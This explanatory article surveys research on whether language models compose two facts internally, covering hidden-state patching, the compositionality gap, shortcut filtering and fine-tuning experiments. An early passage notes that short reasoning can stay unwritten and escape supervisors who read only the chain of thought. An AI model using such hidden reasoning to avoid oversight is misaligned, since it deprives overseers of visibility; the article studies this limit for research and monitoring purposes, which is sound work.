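# Reading Intermediate Steps from Hidden States to Diagnose Failed Multi-Hop Reasoning in Language Models

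## Two-hop questions and how a transformer processes them

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text piece by piece. Training stores many facts in its weights, so it can complete "The performer of Imagine is" or "The spouse of John Lennon is" without looking anything up. A two-hop question requires chaining two such facts, and a multi-hop question requires chaining two or more. For example, to complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon, whom the prompt does not name, and from him to his wife. The model may write down the intermediate step before it answers, in what is called a chain of thought. If it answers directly, any intermediate step has to happen inside the network, as latent reasoning.

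Language models often get two-hop questions wrong even when they "know" both facts, meaning here that they complete both single-fact prompts correctly. If a model's weights are public, researchers can look for the cause by recording the network's internal values while it processes the question. They then check whether and where the intermediate answer, John Lennon, appears in those values.

These failures matter both to people who edit models and to people who supervise them. Editing alters a model's weights to change a stored fact. If an editor replaces the performer of Imagine, the answer to the spouse question should change too, and it will if the model derives that answer from the two underlying facts. But if the model has memorized the answer separately, editing the underlying facts will not be enough, as Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) point out in *Do Large Language Models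 Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*. They cite several earlier studies in which edits failed to carry over to dependent facts. Supervisors hope to catch bad reasoning by reading the chain of thought. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, argue that sufficiently long reasoning has to pass through the written text. Short reasoning can stay unwritten, so someone who reads only the text will miss it. A two-hop question is about the smallest example of such reasoning, and it is convenient to study because the experimenter knows what the hidden step should be. Failure on these questions is not clearly bad for a supervisor, because a model that cannot chain facts silently has to write out the steps.

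### The notation

The running example comes from Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, who write each fact as a triple of an entity, a relation and a second entity:

- (e1, r1, e2) = (Imagine, performer, John Lennon)
- (e2, r2, e3) = (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono)

"Imagine" is the source entity, John Lennon the bridge entity and Yoko Ono the target entity. Yang and colleagues use the same letters but treat each relation as a function, writing the whole question as r2(r1(e1)) = e3. This only makes sense if each relation has one answer, or one much better known than the rest, so they choose facts that meet this condition.

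Two positions in the prompt matter throughout. The first-hop position is the last token of the phrase that describes the bridge entity, here "the performer of Imagine". It is the earliest point at which the model has read everything it needs to work out that the phrase means John Lennon. The last position is the final token of the prompt, here "is", where the model has to produce the answer. Biran and colleagues label these positions t1 and t2. In this wording "The spouse of" comes first, so by the first-hop position the model has already read which fact about Lennon is needed.

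### Tokens, layers and hidden states

The models are transformers. A transformer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. LLaMA 2 7B has 32 layers, LLaMA 2 13B has 40 and LLaMA 3 70B has 80. A hidden state is the vector at one token position after one layer. Together, the hidden states form a grid, with the prompt's tokens running from left to right and the layers from bottom to top.

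Each layer adds two things to the vector it receives. If h(i, ℓ) is the hidden state at position i after layer ℓ, then

h(i, ℓ) = h(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

where a is the output of the attention sublayer and m the output of the feed-forward sublayer, usually called the MLP (for multilayer perceptron). Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. It consists of several heads working side by side, and each head computes a weighted mixture of the states at the current position and the positions before it. It never draws on later ones. The MLP works on one position at a time. A common view treats it as a key-value memory: its first weight matrix responds to patterns in the incoming vector, and its second adds an associated vector for each pattern that is present. An MLP that responds to "Space Needle" might add something that points towards Seattle.

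After the top layer, the output layer converts the hidden state at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the most likely token can be used as the next one. The simplest decoding method applies the same conversion to a hidden state from an intermediate layer.

### Patching

Researchers record hidden states to see what they contain, and intervene on them to find out how they affect the model's answer. Most interventions in this field are some form of patching, which means replacing a hidden state in one run of the model with a state from another run, layer or position, then letting the computation continue and observing the answer.

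In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) run the model three times on "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, they leave the input unchanged, the model predicts "Seattle", and they save every hidden state. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", so the model will probably get the city wrong. In the third, they add the same noise but restore the clean hidden state at one position and one layer. If the prediction of "Seattle" recovers, that state carried information that matters for the answer.

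Meng and colleagues repeated this across the grid for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state, at the last token of the subject's name after layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the MLP's contribution around that state recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers store facts about a subject and output them while the model processes the end of the subject's name. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduces the experiment on a newer model, Gemma-2-2B, and finds the clearest role for MLPs in layers 3 to 10.

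A successful patch is good evidence that a hidden state carries the relevant information, but weaker evidence about which weights store the fact, because information added to the state in one layer can persist through many later layers.

### How a model recalls one fact

The standard account of single-fact recall comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* by Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023). They studied GPT-2 and GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts for each model that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" with the answer "Apple". Their account has three steps.

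First, the model enriches the subject. At the last token of the subject's name, the early and middle layers add a lot of loosely related information to the hidden state, regardless of the question. When Geva and colleagues converted the hidden state for "Iron Man" into vocabulary tokens, the top ones included Marvel, Ultron, armor and Stark. They also counted how many of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, and the share rose through the layers to nearly half. Cancelling the early MLP updates at that position cut this share by about 88% in GPT-2, while cancelling attention updates cut it by less than 30%.

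Second, information about the relation ("is owned by") reaches the last position. Third, attention at the last position extracts the attribute that fits the relation from the enriched subject. Geva and colleagues tested this by blocking attention from the last position to selected tokens over a window of layers. Blocking the relation tokens lowered the probability of the right answer by 35 to 45%, and blocking the subject tokens lowered it by up to 60%. The damage from blocking the subject peaked in higher layers, so the relation arrives first. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, some attention sublayer's update to the last position already had the final answer as its top token. The extraction does more than copy, because it moved the answer to first place from an average rank of around 1,000th in the vocabulary in the enriched subject state.

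This account remains the usual starting point, with amendments. Geva and colleagues themselves found that attention heads store some subject-attribute pairs in their own weights, so MLPs are a main store of facts but not the only one. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) summarizes later work, which describes several mechanisms at the subject, relation and last positions whose contributions add up. Model families may also differ. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports the familiar reliance on early MLPs in GPT and LLaMA models, whereas early attention seemed to matter more in Qwen-based models. However, disabling those attention layers with Meng and colleagues' method barely changed the result, and an effect appeared only with a harsher intervention. *Geometric Factual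 Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) presents a more radical alternative, a one-layer model in which the token vectors encode the facts and the MLP only selects among them. It is unclear how far that result carries over to large models.

The amendment most relevant to two-hop questions concerns which layers a subject has to pass through before the model can answer. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested this in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, using 2,000 prompts per model, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". One of their patches copies the subject's hidden state at some layer into all the layers above it, so that those layers can add nothing at that position. On average, the model could still answer when they froze the state after layer 4.61 in LLaMA 3.1 8B (32 layers) and 7.97 in Qwen3 8B (36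 layers). Retrieval therefore tends to finish early, but it is also spread across layers. A second patch fed individual layers the states for Bill Gates to test which layers the model could do without, and most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them. Hochman and colleagues call the view that facts sit in specific MLP layers "simplistic and misleading".

### Why depth matters

A single-fact prompt such as "The spouse of John Lennon is" contains the subject's name, so every layer from the first upwards can add Lennon's attributes at the position of "Lennon". The two-hop prompt refers to him only as "the performer of Imagine". Some layers must first turn this description into a representation of John Lennon, and only the layers above them can use that representation as the subject when looking up his spouse.

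Information in a transformer moves up through the layers and rightwards along the prompt, never down to an earlier layer. At layer 20, the last position can use what the first-hop position held after layer 19, but not what it holds after any later layer. Suppose the first-hop position first represents John Lennon in layer 15, and the weights that link him to Yoko Ono are in layers 3 to 10. Those layers have already processed that position, at a point when its vector did not yet represent him. The model would then be unable to combine the two facts, even though it has stored both. Biran and colleagues proposed this explanation and tested it by moving hidden states from later layers into earlier ones.

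A written step removes the difficulty. Once the model has produced the words "John Lennon", they become part of its input and enter at the first layer, and what remains is an ordinary single-fact question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the chain of thought as the only route by which a standard transformer can pass information from later layers to earlier ones. (An architecture that runs its layers repeatedly would open another.)

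Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) show in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that the number of layers limits how many computations a transformer can do one after another before it answers, whereas writing out T steps raises that limit to T. Experiments on small models are consistent with this theoretical result. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports on transformers trained to multiply long sequences of elements from a finite group, a task in which the number of dependent steps can grow with the input. The models reached full accuracy at every length with a chain of thought, but without one they failed once the input was too long for their number of layers.

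These results concern chains that grow while the network stays the same size, so they do not prove that two hops are too many. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) restates a theorem that directly addresses function composition, under which a transformer with L layers and H attention heads of dimension d, computing at precision p, cannot compose L functions in sequence when H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)), where n is the length of the prompt. For a 32-layer model the exponent is 2^(−128), so the right-hand side is practically 1 for any prompt. H × d × p is far larger than that in every real model, so the condition is not met. For Gemma 3 27B, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper bound of 11,662 elementary operations in sequence per token, which leaves plenty of room for two look-ups.

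So if depth explains the failures, the more likely cause is where the facts are stored and how many layers remain after the bridge entity appears. This explanation assumes that the upper layers can't retrieve the facts, which Hochman and colleagues give some reason to doubt. For about four in five facts, they found a second set of layers that could also retrieve the answer, ending on average around layer 14 in LLaMA and layer 18 in Qwen. They had to patch the models to make them use these later layers, and they leave open whether a model ever does so without patching.

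## Telling a failed composition from a missing fact or a shortcut

The depth explanation only applies when a model has both facts and fails to combine them. Accuracy on two-hop questions isn't enough to identify these failures, because a model may answer wrongly because it lacks one of the facts, or correctly because it learned the answer as a separate fact. So before researchers look inside a model, they usually also ask it the single-hop questions and sort the two-hop questions by the results.

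| | Two-hop answer right | Two-hop answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both single-hop answers right | Composition or shortcut | Failed composition |
| At least one single-hop answer wrong | Shortcut, or a fact the check missed | Missing fact |

A fact is missing if the model can't produce it even when asked directly. If a model completes "The performer of Imagine is" with "Paul McCartney", it can't reach Yoko Ono through John Lennon, so a wrong answer about the performer's spouse is no evidence about its ability to chain facts. If a model completes that prompt correctly but gets "Imagine is a song performed by" wrong, whether it counts as knowing the fact depends on whether the test requires correct answers to both phrasings.

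A failed composition is a wrong two-hop answer from a model that gets both single hops right. In a clear example from *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), a model asked about the capital of Hamlet's country answered with the bridge entity, "Denmark", instead of Copenhagen. It is less clear what to call a case where a model answers the two-hop question correctly in one phrasing and wrongly in another.

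A shortcut is a route to the right answer that bypasses the bridge entity. The same paper includes the chain from the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris, where a model can easily skip France because the tower is in Paris. The case is borderline when the two steps work in either order. A model asked for the Spanish word for the opposite of "bogus" might translate "bogus" first and then find the opposite. It would bypass the experimenter's intended bridge entity but still combine two steps.

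### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues introduced the usual measure of failed composition in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, which they first posted in 2022. As Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) recount in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, they gave GPT-3 models two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts, and found that the models consistently failed on some questions whose separate hops they could answer. The compositionality gap is the share of such failures among the questions for which the model has both facts:

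gap = (both single hops right, two-hop answer wrong) ÷ (both single hops right)

The bottom row of the table above doesn't enter into it at all.

Counts in *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) show how much difference this makes. The paper uses *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a set of questions with two to four hops introduced to test edited models, and sorts the questions into three groups for each model. In the "Correct" group, the model answered the multi-hop question and all its single hops correctly. In the "Incorrect" group, only the multi-hop answer was wrong. In the "Missing" group, the multi-hop answer and at least one single-hop answer were wrong. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts for two-hop questions.

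| | GPT-J | LLaMA 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 233 | 609 |
| Incorrect | 298 | 420 |
| Missing | 562 | 301 |
| Accuracy over the three groups | 21.3% | 45.8% |
| Wrong answers that involve a missing fact | 65.3% | 41.7% |
| Compositionality gap | 56.1% | 40.8% |

GPT-J gets 860 of these 1,093 questions wrong, but in nearly two thirds of those cases it also fails a single-hop question, so the total overstates how often it fails to chain facts. Among the 531 questions for which it has both facts, it fails on 298, or 56.1%. By contrast, most of LLaMA 3 8B's errors are failed compositions.

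The accuracy scores also exaggerate how much better LLaMA 3 is than GPT-J at combining facts. LLaMA 3's accuracy is more than twice GPT-J's, but it has both facts for 77% of the questions, compared with 49% for GPT-J. If GPT-J had both facts as often as LLaMA 3 and combined them no better than it does now, its accuracy would be about 34%. So at least half of the improvement in accuracy comes from having both facts more often.

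Questions with more hops have more facts to miss and more steps to combine. GPT-J's gap rises to 73% on three-hop questions and 81% on four-hop ones, while LLaMA 3's is 59% on both.

Liu and colleagues sort questions into three groups, leaving out those that a model answers correctly despite failing a single hop. They describe such answers as shortcuts, and *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) treats them as unfaithful reasoning. The three groups total 1,093 questions for GPT-J and 1,330 for LLaMA 3. If both models faced the same questions, at least 237 of GPT-J's answers were shortcuts, slightly more than the 233 in its Correct group.

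Not everyone uses "compositionality gap" for the conditional rate. *AgentCoMa* (2025), a benchmark that mixes commonsense and arithmetic steps, reports an average gap of 29%, which is the difference between how often models solve both steps separately (80%) and how often they solve the combined problem (51%). Models solve both steps separately in about three quarters of the combined problems they fail, so failed compositions make up roughly 37% of all problems. Dividing this by 80% gives a conditional rate of about 46%, which is approximate because the figures are averages over many models.

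A single figure can also obscure large differences between kinds of question. Khandelwal and Pavlick tested LLaMA 3 3B on 18 tasks, including facts, arithmetic and translation, and the model's gap ranged from 20% to 100%. Across tasks, how often the model got all the hops right did not correlate with how often it also got the combination right. For tasks whose steps work in either order, they counted a wrong answer as a failed composition only if the model succeeded on the hops of both routes.

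### What a single-hop check can miss

The gap is only as reliable as the test of whether the model can recall the facts, and GPT-J's results on MQuAKE give some reason to doubt that test. Zhong and colleagues built the dataset from chains of Wikidata facts and dropped every chain with a fact that GPT-J could not recall when given eight worked examples before each single-hop question. By their count, GPT-J therefore recalls 100% of the single facts and answers 40.5% of the multi-hop questions, so all its errors are failed compositions. Yet Liu and colleagues class more than half of their two-hop questions for the same model as Missing. A difference in prompts could explain this. If so, some of the 562 "missing" facts are in GPT-J's weights, and the model could recall them with a different prompt.

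Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, propose a stricter test. They count a fact as known only if the model answers correctly across several paraphrases and also answers the single-hop question correctly as it appears in the chain. They applied this test to 390 questions about dates and the order of events. Depending on the model, between 15% and 44% of the cases that passed the usual single-hop check failed the stricter one. Composition failure rates were 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points higher under the usual check than under the stricter one. This difference is moderate, but the stricter test matters more for studying individual failures. If up to 44% of the cases rest on a fact that the model recalls only in some wordings, a missing bridge entity in the hidden states may only mean that the model did not reliably know the first fact.

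The stricter test also has problems. Yu and colleagues report that base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, gave stable answers to fewer than 15% of the fact questions, and conclude that these models lack the knowledge. But the instruction-tuned version of one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, reached 89.9%. Instruction tuning seems unlikely to have taught it so many dates. The base models may instead have had trouble with the prompts' structured XML format.

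Their most striking result should also be read with caution. Three models with almost equally stable knowledge (88% to 90%) had failure rates of 0%, 12% and 47% on questions that combine two facts. These rates come from samples of 17, 25 and 19 questions, so the highest is nine wrong answers. The questions also ask which of two events came first, which requires comparing two facts instead of chaining them through a bridge entity. A model that guesses will be right about half the time.

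Wording affects two-hop questions as much as single-hop ones. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Gemma-3-1B answered all 40 single-hop questions correctly. It got 11 of the 20 two-hop questions right in each of two phrasings, but only nine were right in both. Its gap is 45% on either phrasing alone, 35% if one right answer out of two is enough, and 55% if both must be right. Zhong and colleagues use a lenient rule for MQuAKE, counting a question as answered if the model gets any of three wordings right.

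Grading errors can also lead to a wrong diagnosis. Most studies compare the model's output with a list of accepted names, so a correct answer under an unlisted name counts as wrong. This can make a fact the model knows look missing on a single-hop question, or make a correct answer to the two-hop question look like a failed composition. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, accept every alias that Wikidata lists, but the answer lists could still contain errors. When all the open-weight models they tested failed a single-hop question, either the list was wrong or the fact was obscure, so they discarded those questions.

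*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar sorting of mathematics problems. GPT-5.5 reviewed the apparent composition failures and flagged 22 to 29% of them as grading or format errors. In a blind check of 34 disagreements, GPT-5.5 had been too generous in about a third. The percentage may well be different for short factual answers, which are easier to grade than mathematics.

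Grading can also err in the model's favour. Yang and colleagues found that some models completed a prompt about a national anthem with a numbered list: "O Canada", "The Star-Spangled Banner", "God Save the Queen". An automatic grader that looks for the right name anywhere in the output will accept this. The researchers excluded such cases, along with those where the model wrote down the bridge entity before the answer, because the reasoning is then no longer latent. A model can also get a single hop right by guessing, for example by placing the University of Washington in the United States because of its name. The guess makes a missing fact look like a known one, so a wrong two-hop answer then looks like a failed composition.

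Researchers usually use greedy decoding, which takes the model's single most likely continuation. This makes results repeatable, but it reduces the model's degree of knowledge to a yes or no. A model that gives the correct answer, "John Lennon", a probability of 45% and another name 46% fails the check, even though it has some knowledge of the fact. Yang and colleagues also tried sampling answers at random with each model's recommended settings. They found only small differences in overall performance, though individual questions could still have changed groups.

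### Deleting parts of the prompt

Single-hop checks can't separate composition from a shortcut when the model gets everything right. Biran and colleagues tried to remove shortcuts before they sorted their questions. They started from well-documented Wikidata entities, which served as bridges, and joined a fact that leads to each one with a fact that leads on from it. Hand-written templates turned these pairs into 82,020 prompts like "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They then gave each model two shortened versions of every prompt:

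- "The spouse of the performer is", without the source entity. If the model still answers "Yoko Ono", it is probably guessing a popular name.
- "The spouse of Imagine is", without the first relation. If the model answers "Yoko Ono" here, it has probably linked her directly with the song.

They dropped a question if the model gave the right answer to either version. This removed between 10% (Pythia 12B) and 14% (LLaMA 3 70B) of the questions and left at least 70,334 for every model.

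From the remaining questions, they drew two subsets per model. The incorrect subset contains failed compositions, where the model answers both single hops correctly but the two-hop question wrongly. The correct subset contains questions where the model answers both the two-hop question and the first hop correctly. They sampled up to 100 correct and 50 incorrect questions for each type of bridge entity. This gave 656 correct and 595 incorrect questions for LLaMA 3 70B, and 172 correct and 372 incorrect for Pythia 12B. Because of the sampling, these numbers can't be used to calculate a compositionality gap.

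A weakness of the correct subset is that Biran and colleagues did not check the second hop. A model could answer "Yoko Ono" to the two-hop prompt but fail on "The spouse of John Lennon is", and the case would still be included. Liu and colleagues would call that answer a shortcut. When Biran and colleagues compare the layers in which entities appear in the two subsets, they may therefore be comparing failed compositions with a mix of successful compositions and answers that never involved a second look-up.

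Prompt deletion takes little compute and needs no access to the training data. But a model can pass both tests and still be using a shortcut. "The spouse of Imagine is" is an odd phrase, and a model may continue it with something irrelevant even if it does associate the song with Ono. The association might also depend on the full wording. If a model has memorized a sentence about the performer of Imagine and his wife, the shortened prompts may not trigger it. And since the test checks only the most likely answer, it misses an association that raises Yoko Ono from 500th place to third, which could still be enough to change the model's answer to the full question.

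The test can also discard answers that come from genuine reasoning. Given the prompt "The spouse of Imagine is", a model might resolve "Imagine" to its singer, John Lennon, and then retrieve his spouse, Yoko Ono. Biran and colleagues would discard this answer even though the model reached it in two hops, filling in the missing relation itself.

Yang and colleagues raise a different objection, that Biran and colleagues dealt with guesses based on the relation but overlooked direct links between source and answer. However, *Hopping Too Late* describes a second shortened prompt that keeps the source entity to catch such links. When Yang and colleagues adopt the method, their second prompt drops the source as well. Their example prompt asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. They shorten it to "In the year, the Summer Olympics were hosted in the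 country of", which can expose only a guess based on the relation. Sohee Yang and Mor Geva co-wrote both papers, so a simple misreading seems unlikely, but the two descriptions still conflict. If Yang and colleagues describe the original filter correctly, Biran and colleagues' correct subset contains more shortcuts than their paper suggests.

### Evidence from training text and edited facts

Another approach is to check whether a model had the chance to learn a shortcut. In *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024) took 3,000 questions from MQuAKE and counted how often the source entity and the answer appear together in Wikipedia. The two appear together at least once for more than two thirds of the questions. For a question about where the manufacturer of Fanta has its headquarters, "Fanta" and "Atlanta" appear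 together 25,834 times. For one about the citizenship of Twitter's CEO, "Twitter" and "United States of America" appear together 35,435 times. But "Jerry Rivers" never appears with "Donald Trump", the listed head of state of his country. Counts in Dolma, a public training corpus, had a correlation of 0.74 with the Wikipedia counts.

The questions Press and colleagues used have the same problem. Yang and colleagues found that for 85.3% of them, the source and the answer appear together in at least one Dolma document. The share was 100% for questions about the capital of a celebrity's country and 20.5% for questions about the country's name in Urdu.

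A model can learn a direct link between a question's source and its answer if they appear together in training text, but their appearing together doesn't prove that the model uses such a link. A model could have read about Fanta and Atlanta thousands of times and still go through the Coca-Cola Company. Some filtering is still sensible, because shortcuts make a model look better at composition than it is. If a third of LLaMA 3 8B's 609 Correct answers came from shortcuts, removing those 203 questions would raise its compositionality gap from 41% to 51%. Yang and colleagues built a dataset, SOCRATES, from questions whose source and answer never appear together in the public corpora they searched.

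Ju and colleagues also tested for shortcuts more directly, by editing facts in GPT-J and LLaMA 2 7B. They checked that the edited model gave the new answers to all the single-hop questions, then asked the multi-hop question. In one example, the dataset lists Jack Dorsey as Twitter's CEO, and the edit changes his citizenship from the United States to Latvia. If the model's answer for the citizenship of Twitter's CEO is still the United States, Ju and colleagues conclude that it is using a shortcut.

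They tried three editing methods on each model and asked every question in three wordings. In 15 to 24% of the edited cases, the model passed all the single-hop checks but still gave the old answer to at least one wording. They summarize this as about 20% of failures. The old answer also persisted more where the source and the answer appear together more often, as expected if the model uses a shortcut.

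The old answer could have another cause. Two of the three methods change weights in a few early layers, ROME at layer 5 or 6 and MEMIT between layers 3 and 7. Hochman and colleagues found that later layers can often retrieve the same fact. If the model looks up Dorsey's citizenship in layers that the edit didn't change, it will answer the two-hop question with "United States" even though it went through the bridge entity as it should. Under Ju and colleagues' test, this would count as a shortcut, and the output alone isn't enough to tell whether the model took one.

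## How often models compose facts without writing out the steps

Estimates of how often a language model composes two facts without writing out the steps range from 0% to more than 80%. The estimate depends on the model, the kind of entity that connects the facts, whether the model learned the facts in ordinary training or in an experiment, and how well the researchers excluded shortcuts.

### Questions without a direct link to the answer

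To build SOCRATES, Yang and colleagues looked for pairs of facts that are well known separately but rarely mentioned together, such as a person's year of birth and the winner of that year's Nobel Prize in Chemistry. They left out questions whose answer has another obvious connection to the person or thing the question starts from. This rule excludes their example about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, because she was born in the host country, the United States, and a model could get it right without knowing the year.

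They also removed questions whose bridge entity is easy to guess from the source's name. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku guess each university's country and each person's country of birth from the name alone, and dropped the question if either model was right. A question about Natalie Portman stayed in because her name doesn't suggest that she was born in Israel.

The strictest filter searched for documents that mention both the source and the answer, under any of their names. Searching about 4.8 billion different documents from six public training corpora cut roughly 100,000 questions to about 32,000. Most of these had a year as the bridge entity, so only a sample of that group was kept, which left 7,232 questions. Of those, 6,975 still had a year as the bridge entity, and only 166 had a country.

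They tested 41 models, left out likely guesses and written-out reasoning, and measured what they call latent composability, which is 100% minus the compositionality gap. The two best models scored as follows:

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| Country as bridge entity | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year as bridge entity | 6.7% | 5.7% |

The overall scores are low mainly because the bridge entity in almost all the questions is a year. If it had been a country in half of them and a year in the other half, GPT-4o would have scored about 45%. When GPT-4o wrote out a chain of thought, it scored 92.8%, and the kind of bridge entity made much less difference. An instruction to think step by step "only internally" didn't help, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 6.1% with it. Larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones from the same family.

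It is unclear why models do so much better with countries than with years. Yang and colleagues suggest that training text may combine facts about countries more often, but they have not tested this. To check whether their filter had missed direct links between source and answer, they used Google Search, which they estimate covers about 400 billion documents, and removed every country question whose source and answer appear together on the web. Only five models still had at least 30 usable questions, and their scores fell by an average of 3% of their original value. Direct links therefore seem an unlikely explanation. A stronger model might still guess a country from a name when GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku could not, which would make the first hop much easier.

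The scores for years may be slightly too high, because a model with only a vague idea that someone was born in the 1950s has about a one in ten chance of picking the laureate for the correct birth year. Yang and colleagues detect guesses by deleting the person from the prompt, but this would not catch this kind of guess.

Yang and colleagues built a second dataset with almost the same mix of question types but without the filters against shortcuts, and models scored about three times as high on it. If shortcuts and guesses explain the difference, about two thirds of the apparent compositions in the unfiltered dataset were not real compositions.

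Yang and colleagues could search the training data of one small model, OLMo 7B. They found 110 questions for which the model knew both facts at some point in training, was probably not guessing, and had never seen the source and the answer in the same training sequence. The model answered 13 of them correctly at some point, in 12 cases only after it had learned both facts. This is good evidence that ordinary training can teach a model to compose facts. However, a question counted as a success if the model got it right at any of 557 checkpoints, so the 12% success rate is a generous estimate of how often the finished model composes facts.

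### Teaching models invented facts

Another way to exclude shortcuts is to use facts that don't exist outside the experiment. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 pairs of facts about fictional people, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in a city called Showing". They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on these facts, meaning that they continued the models' training on a small set of new text.

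For 450 of the pairs, the training text included the two single facts and the two-hop question, answered once with a chain of thought and once directly, so that the models could learn how to answer such questions. For the other 243 pairs, the models saw only the single facts, in separate documents, and Balesni and colleagues tested them on the two-hop questions. The researchers wrote every question and answer in 30 different ways so that the models would learn the facts instead of particular sentences.

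All four models learned the single facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer directly, their accuracy was no better than chance. For the two open-weight models, Balesni and colleagues also measured the loss, which is lower when a model gives an answer a higher probability. The loss for the right cities was about the same as for cities shuffled at random between questions, so learning Russ's spouse and Hay's birthplace didn't make "Showing" a more likely answer.

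The depth explanation alone can't account for an accuracy near zero, because if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of the pairs would have the first fact in an earlier layer than the second by chance. Balesni and colleagues also tested the explanation directly on Llama 3 8B by training the first facts into layers 0 to 12 and the second facts into layers 12 to 24, but the model still failed to compose them. The test was imperfect because training in stages also made the model worse at recalling the single facts.

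A related experiment added a training objective that rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity at the first-hop position in layer 10. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones, so the experiment can't show whether a model that found Hay would then find Showing.

Models did better when both facts appeared together. Llama 3 8B answered some two-hop questions correctly if the two facts had appeared in the same training document. This is weak evidence of composition, because "Russ" appears shortly before "Showing" and the model can learn a direct link between them, as Balesni and colleagues acknowledge. Accuracy fell when they separated the two facts with facts about three other couples, and dropped to chance with ten couples. Llama also had some success without any fine-tuning when the prompt contained both facts, mixed with facts about ten other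 couples. In that case it could take the facts from the prompt instead of recalling them from its weights.

In the most informative experiment, Balesni and colleagues combined an invented fact with a natural one, learned in the model's original training. For example, they taught Llama 3 8B that Scala is the favourite programming language of a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, and then asked who created her favourite language. The model already knew that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across 17 sets of invented facts and 63 types of question, the model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the natural ones, and answered about 20% of the two-hop questions without a chain of thought. Its success rate when it knew both facts was therefore probably around 30%.

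No training document could have linked Nadia Hassan-Virtanen with Odersky, so Balesni and colleagues conclude that models are "undeniably capable" of latent two-hop reasoning. One of their examples has a small loophole. Hassan-Virtanen's country of birth is Finland, and a model could guess this bridge entity because Virtanen is a common Finnish surname. But a surname gives no clue to someone's favourite programming language, and such clues are unlikely to account for the whole result.

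The paper first came out in 2024 as *The Two-Hop Curse* and concluded that models lack a general ability to compose facts they learned separately. The title alluded to the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn that B is A. The experiment with one natural fact contradicts that general claim, and the paper now has a more cautious title and conclusion. The failures it reports may reflect the use of fine-tuned facts more than an inability to compose, possibly because a model represents an entity that appears in only two training facts in a form that is hard to reuse.

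### Natural facts in unlikely combinations

In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, tested how well models compose facts they learned in ordinary training. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop* reports much better results than earlier tests for questions whose intermediate answer is a number.

Greenblatt's questions usually start from a fact whose answer is a whole number, such as an element's atomic number or the age at which someone died, and the model has to use that number to find an unrelated fact. In one two-hop question, the model must name the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Rubidium is element 37, so the answer is the 1937 winner, Roger Martin du Gard. In a three-hop question, the model must give the motto of the US state whose order of admission to the union matches the atomic number of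 cadmium. It has to get from cadmium to 48, from 48 to Arizona, and from Arizona to "Ditat Deus".

The model had to give its answer immediately, and any response with other text before the answer counted as wrong. In the main test, the model read the question and then filler text, the numbers from 1 to 300, before answering.

| | Two-hop, no filler | Two-hop, filler | Three-hop, no filler | Three-hop, filler |
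|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4, a much older model, answered 9.7% of the two-hop and 3.9% of the three-hop questions correctly. Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions.

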